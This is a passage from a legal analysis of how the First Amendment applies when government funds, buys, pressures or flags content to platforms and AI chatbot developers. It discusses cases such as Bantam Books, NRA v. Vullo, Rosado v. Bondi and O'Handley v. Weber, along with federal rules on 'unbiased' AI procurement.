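The University of Michigan's WiseDex used crowdsourced judgments and AI to help platforms flag more posts that broke their misinformation policies. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built Course Correct to show journalists where false claims were spreading online so they could publish corrections there. Meedan, a technology nonprofit, worked on a system for fact-checking in minority communities, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how people judge what they read online.

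In February 2024 the House Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government published a staff report accusing NSF of paying for automated censorship and trying to hide it. Its most damaging evidence was the speaker's notes for the Michigan team's pitch to NSF, in which the team offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". NSF denied engaging in censorship or having any role in content policies. The researchers described their projects as help for journalists, fact-checkers and platforms, none of which had to act on what the tools found.

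Both sides' accounts can be accurate, since the Michigan team offered to take a burden off the platforms, which remained free to decline. The grants matter less to attribution than the committee's report suggests. Michigan and Wisconsin are public universities, so the First Amendment binds them with or without a federal grant. Meedan and MIT are private, and under *Rendell-Baker* a grant would not make them state actors. In all four cases, a user would still have to show that a platform adopted the tool and that the tool led it to remove a post.

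AI does weaken the comparison with *Blum*. The nursing home doctors assessed individual patients, but a platform that uses someone else's classifier may exercise judgment only once, when it adopts the tool, and then apply the developers' idea of misinformation to millions of posts. That one decision is probably enough to make the removals private action. The argument would be much weaker if NSF had dictated the labels in the training data, but the committee did not show that it had.

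The first-round grants had expired by the time the Trump administration took office. In April 2025 NSF announced that it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It then canceled many grants in the field, including Course Correct's.

### *Daily Wire v. State Department*

A plaintiff can also challenge the funding itself, without claiming that the recipient has become a state actor. In *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), the Supreme Court stopped Mississippi from lending textbooks to students at racially segregated private schools. It said that a state may not "induce, encourage or promote" private persons to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do. Taibbi, Shellenberger and colleagues cited *Norwood* in their *Amicus Curiae Brief of the "Twitter Files" Journalists*, filed with the Supreme Court in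 *Murthy*. They argued that federal agencies had outsourced censorship to "cut-outs" in universities and the private sector, and that the government was reading *Blum* too broadly in its own favor.

The fullest attempt to apply this idea to moderation technology was a lawsuit that two conservative publications, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, brought with the State of Texas in December 2023. They sued the State Department over its Global Engagement Center (GEC), which by law could spend its money only on countering foreign propaganda.

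In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Judge Jeremy Kernodle described the plaintiffs' allegations. They alleged that the GEC had paid a contractor to run Disinfo Cloud, an online catalog of more than 350 tools for countering disinformation, some of which used machine learning. More than 2,000 people had access, including staff at social media companies, and a GEC liaison in Silicon Valley encouraged companies to join. The catalog listed NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rate news outlets for reliability and had both rated the two publications poorly. GDI had won $100,000 in a contest that the GEC funded in 2021, and NewsGuard was one of three winners in a 2020 contest on COVID misinformation that carried a $25,000 award.

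The plaintiffs alleged that advertisers and platforms used the ratings to avoid the two publications, which lost money and readers as a result. Texas also alleged that by promoting these tools, the GEC was encouraging platforms to break the state's law against moderating by viewpoint, one of the two laws at issue in *Moody*.

The government replied that the GEC had never funded or promoted technology aimed at Americans, and that it had already ended many of the programs. It argued that any harm to the publications came from private companies that were free to ignore the catalog. NewsGuard also declared that none of its State Department money had paid for its ratings of domestic media (DiResta, 2026, *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*). The plaintiffs answered that this didn't matter, because the GEC had financed NewsGuard's promotion and the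 agency's support for part of a firm's work helped the rest.

In May 2024 Kernodle dismissed one claim under administrative law but let the rest of the case proceed. He was deciding only whether the plaintiffs had standing, meaning enough of a stake in the dispute to sue, and he had to accept their allegations as true at that stage. He relied heavily on the Fifth Circuit's decision in the case that became *Murthy*, calling the causation argument there "indistinguishable". Seven weeks later the Supreme Court reversed that decision because the plaintiffs had not adequately linked the platforms' actions to the government's. Kernodle never had to reconsider his ruling in a published decision on the merits, and he never ruled on an injunction.

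The argument that money is interchangeable would have been hard to sustain. State and local governments had paid for almost everything the Massachusetts school did, yet its firings did not count as the state's, so support for a firm's foreign work should not make its domestic work the government's. The promotion argument was stronger because promoting NewsGuard was the GEC's own act. But the plaintiffs would still have needed to prove that officials meant to promote the domestic ratings, and that advertisers or platforms relied on those ratings because of the promotion rather than because of NewsGuard's own sales efforts.

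No court tested any of this. Congress cut off the GEC's funding in late 2024, the State Department closed its successor office in April 2025, and the Trump administration settled the case a year later. In announcing the settlement, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to "the unlawful practices at issue". DiResta replies that a settlement contains no finding that the practices were unlawful, and that the government by then shared the plaintiffs' political aims. She has a stake in the controversy because she used to work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the research groups that critics have accused of helping the government censor, but the court record supports her first point.

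### What the consent decree forbids

Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas signed the *Consent Decree* (2026) on April 8. A consent decree is a settlement entered as a court order, so a judge can enforce it even though nobody has ruled on who was right. This one binds the State Department until January 31, 2036, a period that includes at least two presidential elections.

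The department may not use technology to knowingly suppress or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or domestic media, or cut off its advertising revenue, and it may not recommend that others do so. It also may not fund, promote or help develop any tool for fact-checking, rating media credibility, countering disinformation or teaching media literacy that is marketed, or that the department intends, for use against such speech. Grants for tools against foreign threats must forbid recipients to use the tools on Americans' protected speech and require "reasonable efforts" to avoid doing so by accident. The decree suggests geofencing, which restricts where a tool works.

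The exceptions still allow the department to do a good deal. It may build and use tools internally to deal with foreign threats to national security, and work with foreign governments and private organizations against those threats. It may also assess tools that incidentally reach Americans' speech, and recommend technology that shows where foreign governments' content comes from or whether it is genuine. Officials can still criticize speech themselves. The definition of fact-checking excludes crowdsourced systems such as X's Community Notes.

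Most of these rules depend on purpose, and a classifier can have effects that nobody intended. A model trained to recognize Russian claims about vaccines will give a high score to an American's post that makes the same claim in the same words. Under the decree, the State Department could still fund the model if it was meant for foreign use and the recipient took reasonable care to limit it to that use. The two publications got stronger protection. The department may not share assessments of tools that have the effect of suppressing or fact-checking their speech, even if that isn't the tools' purpose, except where the law requires it to share information with other agencies.

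Only the plaintiffs, not ordinary users, can enforce the decree, and they must first give the department at least 60 business days to investigate a complaint. The plaintiffs also kept their claims against private companies, including the ones that rated them.

The decree is an unreliable guide to what the First Amendment requires, because the parties could agree to more than a court would have ordered. It forbids the State Department to fund fact-checking of Americans, even though private fact-checking is protected speech and officials may publicly call a story false themselves.

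### Buying a model and dictating its answers

The government can have more influence over an AI system as a customer than as a funder, because a purchase contract can specify how the product must behave. President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when someone asks for facts. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means not manipulating answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

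In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies operate. New contracts for language models must require compliance with the principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. Vendors must supply documents such as their acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works. An agency can ask for more, including the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any user's question) and the results of tests for political bias. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract, and the order then requires the vendor to pay for removing the model. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the office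 extends it.

The memo is milder than the order. It leaves out the words "such as DEI" and, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), reads more like the rules for any high-risk contract. Hickok (2026) criticizes it as too lenient because it lets vendors evaluate their own models and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has repeatedly changed its version of these terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), named DEI as a forbidden dogma and barred models from refusing government requests because of a company's own policies. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that a June draft dropped both provisions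 but tightened the neutrality requirement, so that contractors had to "ensure" compliance rather than only make commercial efforts to comply.

The clause that took effect on October 19 is looser still. It drops most of the language about unbiased AI principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. GSA plans a formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

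The constitutional objection to such terms rests on the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, which bars the government from offering a benefit on condition that the recipient give up a constitutional right, even if it has no duty to offer the benefit. A developer's choices about how its model discusses race or sex are arguably editorial choices of the kind *Moody* protects. The order condemns one side of a political argument by name, listing unconscious bias and systemic racism among the ideas it objects to. Axios noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had said the order was mainly aimed at DEI. If that is its purpose, removing the term from later documents does not fully answer the objection.

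The government replies that it is choosing a product. An agency can ask for an encyclopedia without editorials, and it can invoke the government speech defense when its own chatbot answers questions from the public. In *Rust v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court let the government decide what speech its money would fund. The order also claims no power over what vendors sell to anyone else, and it lets them satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing the judgments they built into their systems.

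The legal outcome depends heavily on whether a vendor can keep the government's version of the system separate from its other versions. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could control what the groups did with its money, but this rule also regulated their beliefs outside the program. *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984) is closer to the technical problem of separating versions. Congress had barred public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials, so a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not use the other 99% to editorialize. The Court held the ban unconstitutional.

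A vendor that can satisfy an agency with a special system prompt is in a much better position than that station. It can sell the government a neutral model and sell everyone else whatever it likes, so the condition applies only to the government's purchase. If compliance depends on how the vendor trained the underlying model, separation could mean training a second model, and the condition begins to govern what the company says to all its customers. The order is ambiguous on this point. It tells agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that the condition covers training, but it also tells them to allow for technical limits and different approaches. A requirement that the government's own copy answer neutrally seems likely to survive a legal challenge. The government would have a weak case if it rejected a suitable government version because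 it disliked the public version's answers.

The government would have a weaker argument if it canceled a contract because the company's executives had criticized the president. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. The case involved a Kansas trash hauler who had criticized the county's commissioners.

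Only the vendor can make these arguments. A member of the public who uses the commercial version has no comparable claim, even if the company gives everyone the model it built for the government because that is cheaper. The order does not require that, so under *Blum* the decision is the company's. Vendors also have a reason to be cautious, because the March draft let GSA keep its test questions secret, and the June draft required GSA to reveal them only if it relied on them to penalize a contractor. A company that doesn't know what will count as ideological content may train its model to avoid a subject, and customers who have never dealt with the government will then get the same evasive answers.

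## When officials press a company to change what its system allows

Even without a purchase contract, an official can change what a company's AI system allows by phoning an executive, sending a letter or complaining on television. Lawyers call this jawboning, meaning informal government pressure on a private company to change how it treats other people's speech. Most jawboning is lawful because officials, like anyone else, may try to persuade companies. It violates the First Amendment when it becomes coercion. The Supreme Court made that distinction in a 1963 case about paperback books and returned to it in 2024.

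### Rhode Island's list of objectionable books

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to fight juvenile delinquency. Its members reviewed books and magazines, voted on which were unsuitable for minors, and sent sellers notices listing 106 titles. They thanked the sellers for cooperating, and added that the local police chief had the same list and that the attorney general would act if anyone refused. Police officers sometimes came by a few days later to ask what a seller had done. Almost all the sellers withdrew the titles, often immediately, according to *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026).

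A distributor and four publishers sued. The commission could not prosecute anyone, and the state's supreme court concluded that booksellers could ignore it because they had nothing to fear from a prosecution if their books were lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Justice Brennan wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. He looked at what the commission was trying to achieve and how the booksellers understood it, rather than at its formal powers. The Court objected that the commission had got books withdrawn without having to prove anything to a judge. It did not decide which of the 106 titles were obscene and therefore unprotected. Brennan added that officials may still consult a distributor privately if they are genuinely trying to help it obey the law.

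The booksellers gave in so easily partly because each title mattered little to them. Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks this is typical of businesses that carry other people's speech. She contrasts them with the steel companies that President Kennedy pressed in 1962 to hold down their prices. Those companies had a lot of money at stake, and they raised prices again within a year. A radio station loses almost nothing by dropping a song, and a social media company loses even less by removing a post. In 1971 the FCC, which licenses broadcasters, circulated a list of 22 songs with supposedly drug-oriented lyrics. Stations across the country stopped playing them, and some dropped every record by artists they thought the agency might dislike.

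### The insurers in *NRA v. Vullo*

Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers and banks. She was already investigating insurance sold to members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), some of it illegal under state law, when a gunman attacked a high school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo then privately told one insurer that she would overlook unrelated technical violations if it stopped providing NRA-branded insurance. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Another company under investigation told the NRA that it would have to drop the group for fear of losing its license.

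The Second Circuit found Vullo's letters even-handed and her enforcement reasonable, and ruled for her. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in May 2024 by nine votes to none. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly." To bring a claim, a plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that a reasonable person could understand, in context, as a threat of adverse government action, made in order to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. A promise to look the other way counts as much as a threat to prosecute. It made no difference that some of the insurance was illegal, because Vullo could enforce insurance law but could not use it to silence the NRA. The Court had only the complaint in front of it, so it decided that the NRA's allegations would amount to a violation if they were true. (An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune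 from damages.)

Lower courts had developed four factors for telling coercion from persuasion, and Sotomayor used them as guides. Judges consider the official's tone and choice of words, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official referred to adverse consequences. No single factor is decisive. The Second Circuit had applied the same factors and reached the opposite result, largely because it considered each letter and meeting separately. The Supreme Court considered them together and gave the letters' polite wording less weight, because Vullo could penalize the companies that received them and had already offered one of those companies a deal.

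### Whether the pressure must be strong, and whether it must work

Before *Vullo*, some courts asked how forceful the pressure was. In *R.C. Maxwell Co. v. New Hope* (1984), a Pennsylvania borough wrote to a bank asking it to remove billboards from its land and mentioned possible legal proceedings. The bank, which wanted the council's good will for a 150-acre development, ended the billboard company's lease. The Third Circuit found no coercion because the borough had used much less governmental authority than Rhode Island had.

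A federal court in Washington went further in *Abu-Jamal v. National Public Radio* (1997). Members of Congress had allegedly threatened the radio network's funding to keep it from broadcasting commentaries by Mumia Abu-Jamal, who was on death row for killing a police officer. The court held that the network could have refused, so canceling the commentaries was its own decision even if the threat was the reason.

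Other courts focused more on what the official was trying to do. In *Backpage.com v. Dart* (2015), the Seventh Circuit ruled against Thomas Dart, an Illinois sheriff who had urged two credit card companies to stop processing payments for a classified advertising site. Dart had no authority to prosecute the companies under the federal laws he cited, and their executives denied that he had coerced them, but the judges thought an empty threat could still be unlawful.

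Lakier argues that *Vullo* settled this disagreement in favor of the second group. On her reading, the First Amendment forbids officials to use threats or promises to get around the limits on their formal powers, a practice she calls constitutional evasion. The ban applies regardless of how large the threat was, whether the company could have resisted, or whether it gave in. Her main reason is that informal pressure happens out of sight, and a company that removes unpopular speech can nearly always point to some motive of its own. If plaintiffs had to prove how much force the official used and what it achieved, most officials would escape liability.

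She is convincing about the strength of the threat. New York law did not clearly allow Vullo to punish an insurer for ignoring its reputational risk, yet the Court accepted the NRA's claim, which is hard to reconcile with *Abu-Jamal*. Her reading is less secure when a company refuses to give in. The NRA alleged that insurers had given in, so the Court did not need to decide what would happen if they had refused. Sotomayor also wrote that the ruling broke no new ground. Justice Jackson wrote separately that coercing a third party is not by itself a First Amendment violation, and that courts must still ask how the coercion affected the speaker.

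This disagreement matters little in practice to a user whose post was removed, because under *Murthy* the user must link the removal to the pressure before the case can proceed. It matters more to a company that refuses a demand and sues the official who made it.

### Room for officials to criticize companies

A serious argument against a broad rule on jawboning is that it would stop officials from doing their jobs. Voters elect politicians partly to complain about powerful companies, and few other people can make a large platform listen. In *Penthouse International v. Meese* (1991), a federal commission on pornography had written to 7-Eleven and other retailers. It told them that a witness had identified them as distributors of pornography and invited them to respond before it published its report. Many of them stopped selling *Playboy* and *Penthouse*. The D.C. Circuit found no First Amendment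 violation, and warned that officials might be "virtually immobilized" if criticizing a publication could count as one. In the billboard case, the Third Circuit was also concerned about companies' freedom. A business may sincerely want to please its community, and a court that treats every such decision as coerced takes that choice away.

Lakier replies that the rule restricts only threats and promises, not criticism. Governor Gavin Newsom of California could call the NRA a "trash organization", and President Biden could accuse social media companies of killing people with vaccine misinformation, as long as neither threatened a penalty. Officials who want to give advice can also make their intentions clearer by explaining which law they think applies and what they have the power to do about it. The Rhode Island commission did not tell booksellers why it objected to any of the titles.

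This answers most of the objection, but it is harder to apply when the threatened penalty is public criticism. Dart's staff told the card companies that the tone of his press conference would depend on whether they had dropped Backpage. Lakier would call that coercion, because Dart got what he wanted without having to defend his accusations in public. Courts have been reluctant to agree, and the line would be difficult to draw. A senator who privately tells an AI company to fix its product before a critical speech next week might be threatening the company or giving it a fair chance to respond.

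Lakier also thinks courts can be too quick to find coercion. In the case that became *Murthy*, the Fifth Circuit held that FBI requests to platforms were coercive simply because they came from the FBI. Under *Vullo*, an official's power is relevant but not enough by itself, so a judge must also consider what the agents said and how the company understood it.

### *Rosado v. Bondi*

The clearest recent example of unlawful pressure on platforms began with a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". According to the *Rosado v. Bondi Complaint* (2026), plaintiff Kassandra Rosado created it so that Chicago residents could share where they had seen Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents and avoid those areas if they were worried about their safety. The other plaintiff, Mark Hodges's company Kreisau Group, made Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations.

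Both companies had looked at these services and allowed them. Members of the Facebook group had written thousands of posts and tens of thousands of comments, and Facebook had removed only five for breaking its rules, according to a passage of the court's opinion reproduced in Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). Facebook had also assured Rosado that violations by individual members didn't hurt the group. Apple had examined and approved Eyes Up only a month before removing it, according to FIRE's *Rosado et al v Bondi et al*. (FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, is the free speech group that represented the plaintiffs.)

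Apple removed Eyes Up from its App Store in October 2025, citing a rule against "mean-spirited" content. Attorney General Pam Bondi boasted on Fox News that Apple had removed ICE-tracking software because the Justice Department demanded it. That same month, the activist Laura Loomer tagged Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem in a post complaining about the Chicago group, and Facebook disabled the group two days later. Bondi announced that Facebook had acted "following outreach from" her department and said people were using the group to dox agents, which means publishing their identities or personal details. Noem wrote that platforms must be "PROACTIVE" in stopping doxxing and that the government would prosecute those who did it. The group had about 70,000 members at the time according to the Miami Herald, though Techdirt put the number near 100,000.

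FIRE sued the officials, not the companies, in February 2026. On April 17, Judge Jorge Alonso, a federal district judge in Chicago, granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the officials had coerced Facebook and Apple. The case was strong under the four factors. Bondi had spoken of demands, she ran the department that prosecutes federal crimes, and both companies had abruptly reversed their earlier judgments. The evidence of threatened consequences was less direct, because Noem had promised to prosecute people who dox agents but had not said that this included Facebook. Still, a company that hosted the group could reasonably have worried about prosecution. The officials also took credit in public, which supplied the link between pressure and removal that the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not show.

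The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which Alonso signed on May 5, barred the officials and anyone acting for them from pressuring Facebook, formally or informally, to suppress Rosado's group, or threatening it with sanctions for reinstating the group. It gave Eyes Up the same protection at Apple. The government's lawyers had seven days to send the order to the relevant staff and to the people at Meta and Apple whom officials had contacted, and then had to report to the court on what they had done. The companies therefore received written notice that they could restore both services without punishment.

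Alonso did not order them to do so. Facebook and Apple were not defendants, and Facebook at least could have objected under *Moody*. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, concludes that the government had in effect already won, because it had kept two tools for monitoring ICE out of use for months and perhaps permanently. That may be slightly too pessimistic about Rosado, who had started a second Facebook group with new moderation rules. The group was still running in May, but she had to rebuild its membership.

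In June the government asked Alonso to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *Trump Admin To Judge* (2026). By the autumn Bondi had lost her job and the case had become *Rosado v. Blanche*. On November 12 the government agreed to a permanent injunction, according to FIRE's *Federal officials agree to end censorship of Facebook group and app*, published the next day. The companies still do not have to restore anything. The plaintiffs also had little prospect of damages, because Congress has never generally authorized damages for First Amendment violations by federal officials, which the proposed JAWBONE Act is meant to do.

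Indiana Public Media's *Federal government backs down in case involving Brown County man's ICE-tracking website* (2026) correctly describes the outcome for Hodges and Rosado, but that outcome helps other people less. Because the government agreed to the order, no appeals court reviewed Alonso's reasoning. His injunction protected only one group and one app, and after he issued it the Justice Department said it would "continue engaging tech companies" about platforms it considered dangerous to federal agents.

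### Demands about a rule or a threshold

Facebook could also have satisfied Noem by training a classifier on posts from groups like Rosado's and setting it to remove any post that appeared to give an immigration agent's location. That one concession would affect every group on the platform, and no official would have to name any of them. People whose posts were removed would probably see a notice that they had broken a rule, and would have no reason to suspect that a cabinet secretary had asked for the rule.

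Officials were pressing companies to change general policies long before AI, and courts have sometimes called it coercion. In *Writers Guild v. FCC* (1976), a federal court in California found that the FCC's chairman had pushed the television networks into keeping sex and violence out of early evening programs. Network executives testified that the decision was theirs, but the judge gave more weight to documents from the time, which showed that the threat of regulation had been necessary. An appeals court later vacated the ruling because it thought the FCC should consider the matter first. *Bee See Books v. Leary* (1968) involved even less selective pressure. New York's police commissioner had stationed uniformed officers all day in shops that sold racy books, and sales in some shops fell by as much as half. The officers never objected to particular titles, and the court held that this made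 the restraint potentially more effective than Rhode Island's, because it affected a shop's whole stock.

So a plaintiff does not need to find a list with their own name on it. But automation makes the effects of a general demand much harder to predict, even for the official who makes it. A lower threshold removes more of the posts the official objects to, but also more that break no rule. The radio stations that dropped an artist's entire catalog overreacted in a similar way, but their staff knew which records they had stopped playing. An engineer who lowers a threshold may never look at the additional posts it removes.

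These mistaken removals raise a problem that neither *Bantam Books* nor *Vullo* had to solve. Suppose a health official threatens a platform to make it remove claims that a vaccine is dangerous, and the stricter filter also deletes a doctor's post that quotes such a claim to refute it. Under *Vullo*, the official must have acted to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. This official wanted the false claim removed and probably would have kept the doctor's reply. Read literally, the test might protect the person who made the false claim but not the doctor.

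*Bantam Books* suggests a better answer, which is that an official who coerces a company into filtering by machine should be responsible for the filter's predictable mistakes as well as its successes. The Court objected to Rhode Island's system because it was likely to suppress lawful books along with obscene ones, without a judge to separate them. Coerced machine filtering creates the same danger. *Heffernan* offers some further support, because the city's factual mistake about an employee's politics did not excuse the city. But the city had singled out the employee it punished, whereas the health official has never heard of the doctor.

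A changed rule can also outlast the official who demanded it. Facebook could restore Rosado's group with a single decision. But after a company has retrained a classifier under pressure, it would have to train the model again to undo the effect, and an injunction against further threats would not require it to do so.

### Demands about a chatbot's answers

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then the attorney general of Missouri, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A conservative website had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey suggested that answers like these might violate Missouri's consumer protection law, demanded internal records about how the companies shape their chatbots' responses, and said the companies might lose their federal immunity from certain lawsuits. Missouri was still a lead plaintiff in the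 case against the Biden administration over pressure on social media companies.

The *Vullo* factors weigh against Bailey's letters. He had direct power to investigate the companies, he referred to legal consequences, and he objected to an unfavorable opinion of a politician. The best defense of the letters is that a state may stop false advertising, and a company that promises a neutral chatbot should deliver one. But a court has no correct ranking of presidents to check the chatbot's answer against. The demand for records would also burden the companies even if Missouri never sued, and a company could avoid future trouble by having its chatbot decline to compare politicians. On Lakier's reading, it would not matter whether any company made that change.

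Dozens of state attorneys general sent a more defensible letter in December 2025. They asked leading AI companies to add safeguards against chatbots that flatter users and encourage their delusions, and warned that such answers could break state law. They too were pressing companies to change what chatbots say, but they were concerned with injuries to users, including children, and explained which kinds of law they thought applied. Under *Bantam Books*, such pressure can be lawful when officials sincerely want a company to obey a valid law. A court would have more reason to be suspicious if the attorneys general used such a letter to object to a chatbot's political opinions.

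A legislator's complaint about a single answer can have a large effect. In October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google that its Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, and she told the company to shut the model down until it could control it. Within days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, though developers could still use it by other means. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a source of facts for the public. Blackburn had a legitimate grievance, since the First Amendment gives little protection to defamation. But while Facebook can delete a false post, a developer has to retrain the model, add a filter or take the model away to correct a false answer, and any of these will affect answers to people who asked about something else.

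Courts have usually doubted that a single legislator can coerce anyone. In *Kennedy v. Warren* (2023), the plaintiffs accused Senator Elizabeth Warren of coercing Amazon by writing to it about a book on COVID-19. The Ninth Circuit upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction, partly because a senator acting alone has no power to punish a company. Lakier thinks *Vullo* requires courts to look more closely at what the particular legislator can do. A committee chair can call a hearing or hold up a bill, and some members have real influence over federal spending. Even under that approach, Blackburn's letter seems closer to an ordinary complaint than a threat, especially since she was asking Google to stop a falsehood about herself.

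Bailey's letters also differ from the older cases in what the official wants. Rhode Island wanted books removed, while an official who dislikes a chatbot's ranking of presidents wants a different answer. Lakier argues that coercing a company to carry speech is as unconstitutional as coercing it to drop speech, because the First Amendment also protects the right not to speak. But she notes that it is difficult to find anyone other than the company who could sue. If a developer quietly retrains its model to describe a president more favorably, no author has had a post removed. A user could claim a right to receive the original answer, but the Court in *Murthy* took a narrow view of claims by listeners.

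Companies seldom sue when officials press them to drop someone else's speech. The insurers did not sue Vullo, the card companies did not sue Dart, and Facebook and Apple did not sue Bondi. Each had more to lose from a conflict with the government than from dropping the speech. An AI developer may be more willing to fight when the dispute concerns its own principles or a large part of its business.

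Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sued the federal government in March 2026. It had refused to let the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label that could drive away military contractors, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government's position. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

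Lin's ruling therefore rested partly on speech, but the speech was the company's own, about a contract dispute. That makes the case closer to *Umbehr*, in which a county could not punish its trash hauler for criticizing officials, than to *Bantam Books*. The government wanted to use Claude for tasks that Anthropic had prohibited, not to change what Claude tells the public about politics.

A developer that sued over pressure on its chatbot's answers would first have to persuade the court that the answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about decisions left to a language model also weigh against the developer. *Bantam Books* protected booksellers even though some of their books might have been obscene, but it might not help the developer,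 because even obscene books are a kind of expression. A court that thought a chatbot's answer expressed nobody's views might not regard changing it as censorship. The developer would have a stronger case if it showed that its employees had deliberately chosen how the model should handle political questions, and that the official was trying to replace their choice.

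## When officials flag content and the company's system decides

In most contact between officials and platforms, an official reports a post that seems to break the company's existing rules, and the company decides what to do. Threats and demands for new rules are less common.

Several companies have built portals for these reports. In 2021 Meta sent staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, instructions for using one. Judge Daniel Collins described the portal in his dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Children's Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024). An official logged in, chose a reason from a menu that included "Vaccine Discouragement", pasted in links to as many as 20 posts, and received a reference number for following up. Portals often move officials' reports ahead of those from ordinary users, and a moderator or a model then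 checks each post against the company's rules.

An official, or an organization that the government funds, can also put a file on a shared list. The list holds a digital fingerprint of the file, called a hash value, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file's data. Each platform that uses the list calculates the same kind of fingerprint for whatever its users upload. If a fingerprint matches, the platform has found a copy of the listed file and can delete it without anyone looking at it again. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced such a list for terrorist images and videos in 2016. (An industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, now runs it, and member companies decide for themselves what to do about a match.)

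An entry on a shared list can affect every later copy of a file, on several platforms, for years, whereas a report through a portal affects only the posts the official picked.

### The joint action test

A user who sues the platform over a flagged post usually argues that the platform acted jointly with the government. The argument goes back to *Lugar v. Edmondson Oil Co.* (1982). Edmondson Oil said that Lugar owed it money. Virginia law let the company ask a court clerk to freeze Lugar's property before trial, and the sheriff carried out the clerk's order. The Supreme Court held that the company had become a state actor by using officials to seize the property.

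Under *Lugar*, the harm must come from a right the state created or a rule it imposed. The defendant must also be someone a court can fairly call a state actor, and joint action is one way to show this.

Plaintiffs usually lose because courts look for official participation in the decision itself. Las Vegas police engaged in joint action with a casino when they trained its security guards and authorized them to issue citations. The California utility PG&E investigated drug use with a government narcotics task force and then barred a worker from its plant. The Ninth Circuit found no joint action because the task force had shared information but had no part in barring the worker. An official's flag looks much more like the task force's information than like the guards' citations.

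### *O'Handley v. Weber*

The leading case on flagging is the Ninth Circuit's *Rogan O'Handley v. Shirley Weber, et al* (2023). O'Handley, a lawyer and political commentator, tweeted shortly after the 2020 election that fraud was rampant and that California should audit every ballot. Five days later, someone at California's Office of Elections Cybersecurity reported the tweet through Twitter's Partner Support Portal, which was open to election officials in at least 38 states. The sender complained that O'Handley had ignored the audits California already did and was creating "disinformation and distrust".

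Twitter labeled the claim as disputed, limited the tweet's reach and recorded a strike against O'Handley's account. It recorded four more strikes for later posts and suspended him permanently in February 2021. He did not claim the state had reported those later posts. He sued Twitter and California's secretary of state.

All three judges ruled against him. Judge Paul Watford based the decision on the "simple fact" that Twitter had followed its own content policy. Twitter's power to restrict the tweets came from its agreement with O'Handley, and he had not alleged that California helped write the policy. The state office had boasted that platforms removed 98% of the nearly 300 posts it reported around the election, but Watford thought this showed only that the office and the companies had similar aims. Twitter's employees had still read the flagged posts and applied the rules as they understood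 them.

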